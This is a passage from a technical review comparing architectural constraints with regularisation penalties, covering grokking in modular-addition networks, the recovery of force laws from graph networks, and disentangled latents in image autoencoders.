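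A bilinear layer can still memorise its training data. One unit can multiply "a is 5" by "b is 4" and add the product to the score for 2, and another can do the same for the next training pair. With enough units, the layer can store every training pair and learn nothing about the pairs outside the training set. The architecture makes the Fourier algorithm easy to express, but whether the network learns it instead of a lookup table still depends on training.

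### Grokking

Networks often memorise the answers to their training pairs first. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers fitted these pairs early but answered new pairs correctly only much later. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Manir and Rupa (2026) give a typical example in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a standard network with two hidden layers on 20 per cent of the pairs for p = 97. It fitted all the training pairs after 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent for thousands of steps and reached 99 per cent only at step 33,000.

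Manir and Rupa describe 20 per cent accuracy as near chance, but a random guess among 97 answers is right only 1 per cent of the time. The architecture probably explains the difference. This network learns a vector for each number and adds the vectors for a and b before doing anything else, so it must give the same answer for (5, 4) as for (4, 5). About 20 per cent of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and the network gets those right as soon as it has memorised that set. The architecture thus gave the network commutativity without help from regularisation, but the network needed another 32,000 steps of training with weight decay to learn the rest of addition.

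### The case for weight decay

Once a network has fitted its training data, it can hardly reduce its error further, so weight decay can strongly influence which solution it moves towards. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues divided grokking into memorisation, the formation of the Fourier circuit, and a clean-up phase, and attributed the circuit's formation largely to weight decay. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that weight decay favours the general solution because that solution produces larger scores from weights of the same total size.

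Manir and Rupa tested this by varying the strength of weight decay in a standard network with four hidden layers. They ran each setting three times for up to 400,000 steps. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the training pairs and reaching it on the test pairs.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
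| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

At 0.002, the network could not fit the training pairs. Manir and Rupa conclude that weight decay is the dominant influence and works only within a narrow range. The upper limit is certainly sharp, but the lower one may result from the length of the experiment. The last column is nearly constant, so the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the strength. If that holds at 0.00001, the delay there would be over two million steps, about five times as long as the runs lasted. The sweep shows that weight decay controls how long generalisation takes, but it does not show that generalisation requires weight decay.

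Architecture had a smaller effect. Manir and Rupa first compared the four-layer network with a one-layer transformer at a single weight-decay setting for each, and the transformer's delay was 1.11 times as long. At the best setting for each, they reported mean delays of 26,800 steps for the four-layer network and 50,800 for the transformer, a ratio of 1.90. They treat 1.90 as definitive, although their abstract still gives 1.11. The ratio rose only because the four-layer network's delay fell, since the transformer's mean was 50,800 steps in both comparisons. With five runs each and a standard deviation of 38,745 steps for the transformer, the difference between the networks could be due to chance. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture.

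Some apparent effects of architecture came from weight decay. In one experiment, all five four-layer networks failed to generalise, and Manir and Rupa blame depth. But none of those networks fitted the training pairs, and a four-layer network twice as wide, with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.002, generalised in all five runs. The better hidden unit also differed between the two settings. GELU, a smooth version of max(0, z), was over four times as fast as max(0, z) in the wider network, but in the narrower one it failed every time while max(0, z) succeeded twice.

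In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different times between memorisation and generalisation, then restored its original value. They followed 239,260 such interventions across three tasks, including modular addition. Early changes affected when networks generalised, but in no consistent order. Later in training, stronger increases brought generalisation forward more, and stronger decreases delayed it more. Late changes also led to solutions increasingly close to the one reached without intervention, in the sense that moving the weights in a straight line from one to the other did not raise test error. This suggests that late in training, weight decay mostly sets how fast a network approaches a solution that is already determined. However, all these networks had weight decay for most of their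 training, so the experiment cannot show what would happen without it.

### Generalising without a penalty

Gromov (2023) was among the first to report grokking without regularisation, in shallow networks trained with squared error. Other networks seemed to need weight decay to grok, especially when trained on few pairs. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) traced much of this need to rounding errors.

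Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, an error measure that exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities. Once a network has fitted all its training pairs, it can keep reducing this error by scaling up all its scores equally, which doesn't change its answers. The scores eventually grow too large for the computer's usual 32-bit arithmetic, in which adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's score leads the others by more than about 16, the computed error is exactly zero and the right answer stops contributing to the gradient. If this happens on enough training pairs, the network stops learning before it generalises. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the scores small.

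Prieto and colleagues removed the problem without adding a penalty or noise, by replacing the exponential with a function that grows linearly for large scores. A standard network with two hidden layers, trained on 40 per cent of the pairs for p = 113, then generalised without weight decay, although it had stayed at chance level with the usual error function. Its weights grew substantially during training, so generalisation did not depend on shrinking them. In a separate experiment, networks generalised without the usual delay when the optimiser ignored the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights.

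The output weights of the network without weight decay were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those Nanda and colleagues found. This suggests that the parts themselves can emerge without a penalty. Prieto and colleagues caution that these results are "very superficial", and they did not compare the network in detail with one trained with weight decay.

The way a network receives its inputs can also remove the need for regularisation. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 zeros and ones instead of marking it with 113 entries. The shorter codes made memorising harder, so the network improved on training and test pairs at the same time without a regularisation penalty. This limit, fixed before training, replaced weight decay. But they report the network's accuracy and not its internal frequencies, so it isn't clear whether the shorter codes also made it easier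 to understand.

Hwang and Park likewise trained a standard two-layer network to perfect test accuracy without weight decay. They trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, which makes the task much easier because 80 per cent of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. They argue that networks generalise when they learn the symmetries of the task, such as a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). In their account, weight decay mainly acts afterwards, compressing the network's internal representation into a simple shape, so it may matter more for interpreting the network than for getting correct answers.

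To test the role of symmetry, Hwang and Park penalised networks for giving different predictions on inputs that should have the same answer. Without weight decay, this reduced the time to generalisation by up to two orders of magnitude. The penalty is still a form of regularisation, but it targets a known property of the task. Manir and Rupa's network had the first of these symmetries built into its architecture, because it added the two vectors. The second symmetry is harder to build in because it involves several additions in a row. None of these studies compared the two methods directly.

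These results show that standard networks, which have no multiplicative structure, can find a Fourier solution without a penalty once the rounding problem is gone. So if a bilinear network also finds one without a penalty, that alone is little evidence that the bilinear form helped.

### A few frequencies or all of them

Even when the algorithm is known, it is unclear which version of it is the best decomposition. A network that uses five frequencies has fewer parts to study, but one that uses all 48 scores the correct answer above wrong ones by a larger margin and treats every frequency alike, which some researchers would consider closer to the ideal solution. The same measurement, such as how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, would count in favour of one network and against the other.

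For one kind of network, Morwani and colleagues (2024) derived the version that uses all frequencies. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarise it, the theorem covers wide networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, trained on all pairs. Among weights of a given size, it picks out those that give the right answer the largest lead on the hardest pair. With these weights, each hidden unit uses a single frequency, and the units together use all of them.

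The theorem measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding up the cubes. Doubling all of a squaring unit's weights makes its output eight times as large, so each unit adds to this measure in proportion to its output. Spreading the same total output over more frequencies therefore leaves the measure unchanged. Under ordinary weight decay, the penalty grows with the 2/3 power of the output, as it does for the three-factor products described earlier. Dividing the same total equally among 48 frequencies then makes the penalty 3.6 times as large as using one. Networks of squaring units trained with ordinary weight decay therefore won't necessarily use all the frequencies, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches the solution it describes.

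Trained networks vary in how much their representations of numbers are concentrated in a few frequencies. In Manir and Rupa's four-layer networks, the five strongest frequencies accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the vectors that represent the numbers, with either GELU or max(0, z). In the transformer, the figure was 98.5 per cent. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes concentration, but the transformer also had a different optimiser and a much stronger weight-decay setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention or the training settings caused the difference. They also measured only one run of each network.

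A more controlled experiment kept the architecture fixed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained standard networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each on addition modulo 31. All the networks had weight decay. In one version, the researchers rescaled the gradients entering the first layer so that every hidden unit received a training signal of the same size. They measured the effective number of units from the units' outgoing weights, using the formula that Pearce and colleagues used for eigenvalues.

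| | Ordinary gradients | Equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of hidden units | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy with only the 6 strongest frequencies | 86% | 69% |
| Accuracy with only the 10 strongest frequencies | 100% | 93% |
| Average share of a unit's input weights at its main frequency | 67% | 88% |

Both networks use the Fourier algorithm. The network trained with ordinary gradients used fewer units and relied on fewer frequencies, while the one trained with equalised gradients had units that were each closer to having a single frequency. Which network someone would prefer depends on whether they want a short list of parts or want each unit to have one meaning.

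Sager and colleagues traced the difference to the balance between each unit's gradient and its weight decay. When the gradient is small, weight decay outweighs it and the unit ends up almost unused, which happened to about 84 of the 256 units under ordinary training. Adjusting each unit's weight decay without changing the gradients had the same effect as equalising the gradients. The number of units in use therefore depends partly on how the optimiser applies weight decay, so a small number does not show that the task or the architecture required so few.

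They also tested Nero, an optimiser that has no weight decay but holds the size of each unit's incoming weights fixed. With this constraint in place of the weight penalty, the network still generalised, though later than with the usual optimiser. It used almost all its units, so the constraint did not reduce the number of parts.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a second solution to modular addition, in which the scores also depend on the difference between a and b. Sager and colleagues found no sign of this dependence in any of their networks that generalised. Formulas based on the Fourier algorithm explained 57 per cent of the variation in scores with ordinary gradients and 42 per cent with equalised gradients. These formulas, fitted only to the training pairs, still classified every test pair correctly, so the algorithm is enough to produce the right answers even though it leaves much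 of the variation in the scores unexplained.

Another measure, which doesn't require counting frequencies, is the share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on a + b. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tracked it in 20 networks with one hidden layer and p = 31. While test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent, the share rose only from about 2 to 12 per cent. A network can therefore perform well with a low share, and even the ideal network of squaring units reaches only 40 per cent. The measure is useful for following one network through training, but bilinear units would score higher than squaring units simply because their products contain fewer unwanted terms.

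None of these experiments compared bilinear, gated and standard networks under the same conditions without regularisation. An unreviewed forum post reports such a comparison, but it relied largely on single training runs, and the forum's automated filter rejected it. Its bilinear network used nearly all frequencies, while its standard network used five to seven. Its author regarded the bilinear network as more structured.

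A proper test would train bilinear and standard networks with and without weight decay, use the same optimiser and error function throughout, and prevent the rounding errors that stop networks without weight decay from learning. It would also have to report the number of frequencies and the purity of individual units separately, because a single score for how clean a network is could reverse the ranking.

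## Recovering force laws: a narrow channel against a penalty

Researchers have compared a structural limit directly with penalties on a task with a known answer. They simulate particles that attract or repel each other according to a law they choose, and train a network to predict how each particle accelerates. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the forces between pairs of particles appear inside the trained network, although the training data don't include those forces. The paper describes its result as the first explicit demonstration that a network of this kind learns forces.

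### Messages between particles

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network that treats each particle as a point connected to all the others. It predicts accelerations in three steps.

1. An edge function, itself a small neural network, takes the properties of two particles, such as their masses, charges and positions, and outputs a list of numbers called a message. It does this for every pair.
2. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, component by component.
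3. A node function, a second small network, takes this sum and the particle's own properties and outputs the particle's acceleration.

Newton's laws have the same form. The net force on a particle is the sum of the forces from all the others, and its acceleration is that force divided by its mass. The network can therefore solve the task by making each message a force. No message can depend on a third particle.

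This structure also makes it easier to find a formula for the force. Cranmer and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches many candidate formulas for a short one that fits. If the edge function and the node function each require searching a billion candidates, searching for both at once means a billion times a billion combinations. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, two searches of a billion are enough. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search on the raw particle data instead, it produced only meaningless formulas.

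### Why accurate predictions can hide the forces

In two dimensions, a force has a horizontal component f_x and a vertical component f_y. Suppose that each message has three components,

(f_x + h, f_y, h),

where h is any function of the two particles, such as the cube of the distance between them. The node function can subtract the third sum from the first, so the predictions are perfect. But if h varies much more than the forces, the two components that vary most will consist mainly of h. A message with 100 components has room for 98 such functions.

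A message with only two components has no room for h. To see what it must contain, ignore mass and let φ be the node function. Two neighbours send messages e₁ and e₂ and exert forces f₁ and f₂. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then

φ(e₁) = f₁, φ(e₂) = f₂ and φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂.

So φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂), and a continuous function with this property is linear. If messages have as many components as forces, φ is invertible, so every message is a linear transformation of the force.

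The data do not determine which linear transformation this is. If the messages are (f_x + f_y, f_x − f_y), the node function can recover the force by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two components. For particles joined by springs, Cranmer and colleagues recovered a message component that, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, was

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical displacements between the particles and r is their distance. The second factor correctly shows that the force vanishes at a distance of 1. The first mixes the two directions in a proportion that another training run could change, a problem that also affects the latent variables of image models.

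The same argument suggests that the forces are present even in a 100-component message, as long as the predictions are accurate. Since φ is linear, some weighted sum of all 100 components should equal each force component. Cranmer and colleagues tested whether individual components were readable rather than looking for that sum. Their test is closer to what someone inspecting the network would need.

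### The four networks

Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network:

- one with 100 message components and no penalty on them
- one with a narrow channel, whose messages had two components in two dimensions and three in three
- one with 100 components and an L1 penalty on the messages
- one with 100 components and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far each component's distribution is from standard random noise.

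The L1 penalty discourages a function such as h because h adds to the penalty without improving the predictions. The network could reduce this penalty by shrinking the messages and scaling their sums back up, but all four networks also had weight decay, at a strength of only 0.00000001, which slightly penalises the larger weights this requires. So even the first network had some regularisation.

The KL version combines a penalty with noise. For each message component, the edge function outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the network draws the component's value at random from a distribution with that mean and variance. The penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ²), which is lowest when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the component is pure noise. Conveying a signal ten times as strong as the noise raises the penalty by at least 2.3 if one component carries it, and by at least 3.9 if two components share it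 equally. The penalty therefore pushes the network to use few components.

To compare messages with forces, Cranmer and colleagues selected as many message components as the space has dimensions. They took the components that varied most, or, for the KL network, the ones with the highest KL divergence, and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the messages that this fit explains.

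| Force | 100 components, no message penalty | Narrow channel | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
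| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The L1 network beat the narrow channel only on springs in three dimensions, although Cranmer and colleagues write that it showed the highest correlations. On charged particles, its messages were no closer to the forces than those of the network without a message penalty. Cranmer and colleagues don't explain this failure. Very large forces at short distances probably aren't the whole reason, because the 1/r² law also produces them and the L1 penalty worked on that law.

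The formula search gave a similar ranking. It recovered the correct law from the narrow channel in all eight cases, from the L1 network in all but the two charged systems, and from the network without a message penalty in none. The appendix counts four successes for the KL network, but the text gives one of these, springs in three dimensions, as an example of failure. Cranmer and colleagues used a different search program for the count than for the examples, which may explain the conflict.

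The ranking was different for predictive accuracy. On twelve systems, including damped springs and a force that switches off at short range, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four versions on eight and tied for lowest on a ninth. The narrow channel had a higher error than the L1 network on nine of the twelve. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that wide networks may be easier to train in limited time because they are more likely to contain a small part with favourable starting weights. The KL network was much less accurate, with an error of 3.8 on springs in three dimensions, compared with 0.11 for the narrow channel.

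On charged particles in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error, 0.94, but the forces explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in its main message components. Selecting the most accurate model would therefore have meant selecting one of the least interpretable.

### A second comparison, with pruning

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a paper on a software library that finds formulas for parts of trained networks, repeated the experiment with four of the force laws in two dimensions. It added a fifth version, which starts with a wide message and gradually switches off the components that vary least, until two remain about two-thirds of the way through training. The components that vary most may not be the most important, since h can vary more than the forces. But training continues after each cut, and a two-component message can no longer carry h and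 still predict well.

Each network has two message components on each of four systems, so the search can recover at most eight formulas per network. The errors are on test data and are comparable only within a column.

| Network | Formulas recovered, of 8 | Error: charges | Error: 1/r | Error: 1/r² | Error: springs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components, no message penalty | 4 | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 |
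| Narrow channel | 8 | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 |
| L1 penalty | 6 | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty | 4 | 39.80 | 15.40 | 57.80 | 7.29 |
| Pruned to two components | 8 | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 |

The narrow channel again revealed the forces better than either penalty, and pruning matched it. The network without a message penalty did much better than in the earlier study, but the count overstates its success because both of its formulas for springs contained only the vertical displacement, so neither described the horizontal part of the force. Tan and colleagues used deeper edge and node functions than the 2020 study and counted each component separately, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Neither paper reports how much its results vary between training runs.

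Even some of the successful formulas, those for the 1/r and 1/r² laws, described accelerations rather than forces, because they left out the mass of the particle that receives the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can output the acceleration each neighbour causes, so the node function only has to add these up. This predicts exactly as well as outputting forces and dividing by the mass afterwards. A formula that Cranmer and colleagues recovered for the 1/r² law in three dimensions also leaves out the receiver's mass. The graph structure and the narrow channel together therefore do not determine whether the edge function or the node function divides by mass.

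### Knowing the width in advance

The graph structure alone did not make the forces reliably readable. With the correct message width, it made them readable without the L1 penalty, even for charged particles, where the penalty failed. This is stronger evidence that architecture can replace regularisation than the digit experiments with bilinear layers, where readable parts depended on noise. But the designers chose the width because they knew that forces in two-dimensional space have two components, which is part of what the network was supposed to reveal.

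The right width was easy to know here because the network predicts an acceleration, which has as many components as the force. In other problems, the number of quantities that parts of a system exchange may be unknown. The example with h shows that one spare component is enough to hide the forces, and a single component cannot convey a two-dimensional force. A designer could train networks of several widths and look for where the error rises sharply, but neither study tested a wrong width. The studies also did not combine the narrow channel with an L1 penalty, so they cannot show whether the penalty would have added anything.

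Pruning, as Tan and colleagues used it, requires knowing the system's dimension beforehand, just as the narrow channel does. They present pruning as a way to avoid this requirement, but in their experiment it stopped when the width matched the system's dimension, and SymTorch's *API Reference* lists the final width among the settings a user must supply.

A worked example in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* illustrates what can happen when the data do not determine the width. The task is to predict

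y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄

with a network whose first part has 32 outputs and whose second part is a single linear layer. The user sets the final width to two, one for x₀² and one for sin x₄. After pruning, the formulas for the two remaining outputs are approximately

−9.2x₀² + (x₀ + 3.8) sin x₄ and 9.1x₀² − 5.0 sin x₄.

The demo describes these as linear combinations of the two original functions, which is roughly true apart from the extra x₀ in the first. Both are also close to multiples of y. Because the second part of the network is linear, one output equal to y would have been enough to fit the data. Keeping two outputs did not separate x₀² from sin x₄.

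An L1 penalty needs no target width, which is useful when the right width is unknown. Cranmer and colleagues applied their L1 network to a simulation of 215,854 dark matter halos, clumps of matter held together by gravity, to predict the density around each halo. Of the 100 message components, one had a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the other 99 were all below 0.00000001. The formula they extracted had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. There is no known law to check it against, but the search found a formula of the same form after they removed the densest fifth of the halos from the training data. On those excluded halos, the formula had an error of 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network it came from.

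Cranmer and colleagues also built a version whose width is fixed at one because energy is a single number. It predicts the system's total energy as a sum of one term per particle and one term per pair, then derives the motion from that total. They state that this design therefore needs no regularisation. It had the lowest error of the five versions on five of the twelve systems, and it recovered the correct 1/r energy for charged particles, where the L1 penalty had failed.

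Their appendix nevertheless describes a penalty on the pair term, because that term can absorb energy that belongs to single particles. Pairwise terms in additive models have the same ambiguity. For charged particles, the recovered pair energy was

0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the charges. Only the first term depends on the distance between the particles. The others have no effect on the motion, so more simulations of the same kind could not determine their values.

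## Separate latent variables in image models

In the force-law networks, a two-component message could mix horizontal and vertical forces in any proportion without making the predictions worse. Image models that compress a picture into a few numbers have the same freedom. In an autoencoder, one network, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. The two networks are trained together by comparing the rebuilt image with the original, so nobody has to label the images.

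Ideally, a model of images that each show one object in a room would have one latent for the object's colour, another for its shape and another for the camera angle. *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding* (Burns, Sarna and colleagues, 2021) calls a representation *disentangled* if each of its dimensions corresponds to one such factor and changes relatively little when the others vary. Someone could then find out what a latent means by varying it and watching how the picture changes. If an autoencoder is trained only to rebuild images, its training objective doesn't favour this arrangement.

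### The penalty and the rotation it cannot see

The usual remedy is a penalty on the latents. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, treats its latents as Cranmer and colleagues' KL network treats its messages, with noise and a KL penalty. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × (sum over latents of ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)).

where μ and σ² are again the mean and variance that the network outputs. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE uses a larger value. The hope is that latents pulled towards independent noise will match the factors a person would name.

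Independence alone cannot achieve this. Suppose that hue h and size s are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables,

a = (h + s)/√2 and b = (h − s)/√2.

The joint density of h and s depends only on h² + s², which equals a² + b². So a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A decoder that receives a and b can recover h and s, then draw the picture as before. It produces the same images with the same frequencies, but changing a alters both hue and size. No number of unlabelled images can show which pair of latents is right.

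The argument also holds for independent factors that follow other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and undo the stretching. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), concludes that learning disentangled representations without supervision is theoretically impossible.

The result applies when nothing further is known about the model or the data. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around it: restricting the functions the decoder can compute, or adding structure to the distribution of the latents, for example by observing the effects of interventions on them. A few labels also help. On the seven datasets in his thesis, Locatello found that imprecise labels for 0.01 to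 0.5 per cent of the images were enough. Of these options, only restricting the decoder is an architectural constraint.

In practice, the β-VAE penalty can favour one rotation over another, because the encoder sets the noise on each latent separately. Suppose the reconstruction error is half of (100 × the squared error in size + the squared error in hue). If size and hue have separate latents, the encoder can store size precisely and leave hue noisy. If each latent is an equal mixture of size and hue, both latents have to be precise. With β = 1, the reconstruction error and the part of the penalty that depends on the noise add up to 2.65 for separate latents and 3.94 for mixed ones. If errors in size and hue had equal weight, the total would be the same for every rotation. The penalty therefore favours latents that differ in how strongly they affect the pixels, and these need not be the true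 factors.

### One latent, one layer

Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2020), in *Structure by Architecture*, removed the penalty and changed the decoder instead. They divide the latent vector into segments U₁, U₂ and so on, and each segment enters the decoder at its own layer:

Sᵢ = fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the partly built image after step i. A small network turns Uᵢ into a scale and a shift, which the decoder applies to every pixel of Sᵢ₋₁. Several ordinary layers then process the result. The decoder starts from a fixed S₀ that is the same for all images, and training minimises only the reconstruction error.

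The order of the segments matters because U₁ passes through many layers and the last segment passes through few. Complicated properties such as shape and camera angle tend to end up in the early segments, and simple ones such as colour in the late ones.

The main test used 3D-Shapes, a set of synthetic images with known, independent factors. Leeb and colleagues trained five networks of each kind and scored them with several measures.

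- *DCI disentanglement* measures whether each latent is about one factor. A separate model predicts the factors from the latents, which shows how important each latent is for each factor. A latent that is important for only one factor scores 1, and one that is equally important for all scores 0. With six factors, a latent split evenly between two scores 1 − log₆2 = 0.61. The final score is a weighted average over latents.
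- The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, measures whether each factor has one latent to itself. For every factor, it compares the most informative latent with the runner-up.

If two latents both encode hue and nothing else, each gets a perfect DCI disentanglement score, but the gap for hue is zero.

| Model | How latents enter the decoder | Penalty on latents | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, 12 segments | one per layer | no | 0.974 | 0.537 |
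| Ladder VAE, 12 levels | one per level | yes | 0.832 | 0.553 |
| Adaptive | all at every layer | no | 0.299 | 0.062 |
| Standard autoencoder | all at the start | no | 0.307 | 0.092 |
| VAE | all at the start | yes | 0.314 | 0.138 |
| β-VAE | all at the start | yes | 0.235 | 0.127 |
| β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between latents | all at the start | yes | 0.410 | 0.237 |

The most informative comparison is with the adaptive network, which has the same layers as the structural network but passes the whole latent vector to each one. That change alone reduced the DCI score from 0.974 to 0.299. By contrast, an ordinary VAE penalty barely changed the standard decoder's score.

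The β-VAE might have scored higher with a stronger penalty, which weakens its low score as evidence against penalties. Leeb and colleagues tried values of β from 2 to 16 and kept the model with the smallest validation loss, which had β = 2. A small loss does not mean the latents are well separated, and if the loss included the penalty, choosing the smallest loss favoured a small β almost automatically.

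These models include all but one of those needed for the four-way comparison proposed in the opening section. The missing one is a structural network with a VAE penalty. The ladder VAE comes closest, but it also divides its encoder into levels and feeds in the latents differently, so its slightly higher MIG doesn't show that the penalty helped.

The measures also rank the models differently. In the 2021 version of the paper, Leeb and colleagues also reported *completeness*, which, like MIG, measures whether each factor is confined to one latent, but takes all the latents into account. The structural network scored higher than the ladder VAE on completeness (0.900 against 0.832) but lower on MIG (0.586 against 0.662). That version gave the structural network a DCI disentanglement score of 0.999, slightly higher than the published figure of 0.974.

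Wider segments gave lower scores. DCI disentanglement was 0.865 with the 12 latents split into six segments of two, and 0.740 with the same 12 split into four segments of three. Nothing in the architecture separates latents within a segment. Leeb and colleagues point out that the scores assess each latent individually, so they understate how well the segments are separated from each other.

Results were also weaker on MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images. The structural network's DCI scores were 0.642 on simple renderings, 0.411 on realistic renderings and 0.374 on photographs. These are the highest scores in the published tables, but the table for photographs omits a six-level ladder VAE that scored 0.410 on them in the 2021 version.

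The structural network separated factors only roughly on photographs of celebrities' faces. Leeb and colleagues replaced a quarter of the latents at a time and labelled the effects by eye: expression, orientation and facial features, hairstyle, and colours. No single latent controlled one of these. Faces also have no agreed list of factors, so the separation cannot be scored against one.

### What the layered decoder forbids

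The layered decoder still allows mixed latents. It could receive the latent a at one layer, keep it in the partly built image, and compute hue and size when it receives b at the next. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that their model isn't guaranteed to recover the true factors without supervision, and they describe part of its effect as a weak bias.

Some of that bias comes from how training starts. At first, every scale is about 1 and every shift about 0, so no latent affects the image. A latent gains an effect only if it helps the reconstruction, and on 3D-Shapes several latents stayed unused. VAEs often leave latents unused too, because using one increases the penalty, but here it happened without a penalty. The adaptive network starts the same way, so the starting values alone can't explain the high scores, but Leeb and colleagues did not test how much the structural network depends on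 those values.

The VAE penalty is also meant to let the decoder generate new images from random noise. Leeb and colleagues replace noise sampling with *hybrid sampling*. They store the latents of 128 training images and build a new latent vector by taking each part from a randomly chosen stored image. This works well only if the parts are close to independent. Hybrid sampling often gave better images than noise sampling, even for VAEs.

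### Objects in separate slots

When a picture contains several objects, the latents for one object should be separate from those for another, and within each object, colour should be separate from position. Object-centric models separate the objects through their architecture. They divide the latents into slots, decode each slot into part of the picture, and combine the parts using masks that determine which slot supplies each pixel.

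Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, trained three such models, MONet, GENESIS and IODINE, with and without their regularisation of the latents. He extended the DCI scores to measure separation between objects and separation between properties independently. A third score, the adjusted Rand index, compares the masks with the true outlines of the objects, without using the latents. The table gives results for Multi-dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes. Each cell gives the score in per cent with regularisation, then without it, averaged over three runs.

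| Model | Objects separate in latents | Properties separate in latents | Pixels grouped by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet, masks from attention | 52 → 60 | 39 → 29 | 95 → 98 |
| MONet, masks from latents | 75 → 69 | 59 → 35 | 80 → 91 |
| GENESIS | 90 → 64 | 72 → 65 | 85 → 96 |
| IODINE | 70 → 35 | 37 → 17 | 80 → 75 |

Without regularisation, the properties became more entangled in every model. But the masks matched the objects better in three of the four models, and the drop in the fourth, IODINE, was within the variation between runs. On CLEVR6, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional scenes, both latent scores fell in all three comparisons, while the pixel score changed by at most two points.

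Dang-Nhu infers that the architecture alone causes the visual separation of objects. The results support this for pixels, but they also show that the slots still needed regularisation to separate objects in their latents. A slot can reconstruct only a red square while its latents also carry information about a blue circle. Someone who judged these models by their masks would usually prefer the unregularised version and so get more entangled latents.

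The slots contain no structure that separates colour from position, so it makes sense that regularisation mattered there. Leeb and colleagues' decoder treats each latent differently, and it separated properties without a penalty, though only in scenes with a single main object. Putting a layered decoder inside each slot would show whether structure could separate both objects and their properties, but neither study did this.

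### A decoder that rules out the rotation

For one kind of decoder, Lachapelle and colleagues proved that the structure determines the latents. An *additive decoder* produces a separate image from each block of latents and adds the images together:

image = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + …

It has the same form as the additive models of house prices, except that the inputs are unknown and the network has to learn them.

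To see why this helps, suppose that an image shows two balls at heights p and q, and that one pixel has brightness f(p) + g(q). Now suppose a network learns the rotated latents a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2. In terms of these, the pixel's mixed derivative with respect to a and b is

½(f″(p) − g″(q)).

If the learned decoder is additive in a and b, this must be zero for every pixel and every pair of heights. If even one pixel responds to the two balls with different curvature, the rotated decoder is not additive and the architecture excludes it. If every pixel responded linearly, both second derivatives would be zero and the architecture would allow the rotation.

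The learned latents could also be related to the heights in a more complicated way than a rotation. With subscripts for derivatives, the condition for each pixel is then

f″·pₐp_b + g″·qₐq_b + f′·pₐb + g′·qₐb = 0.

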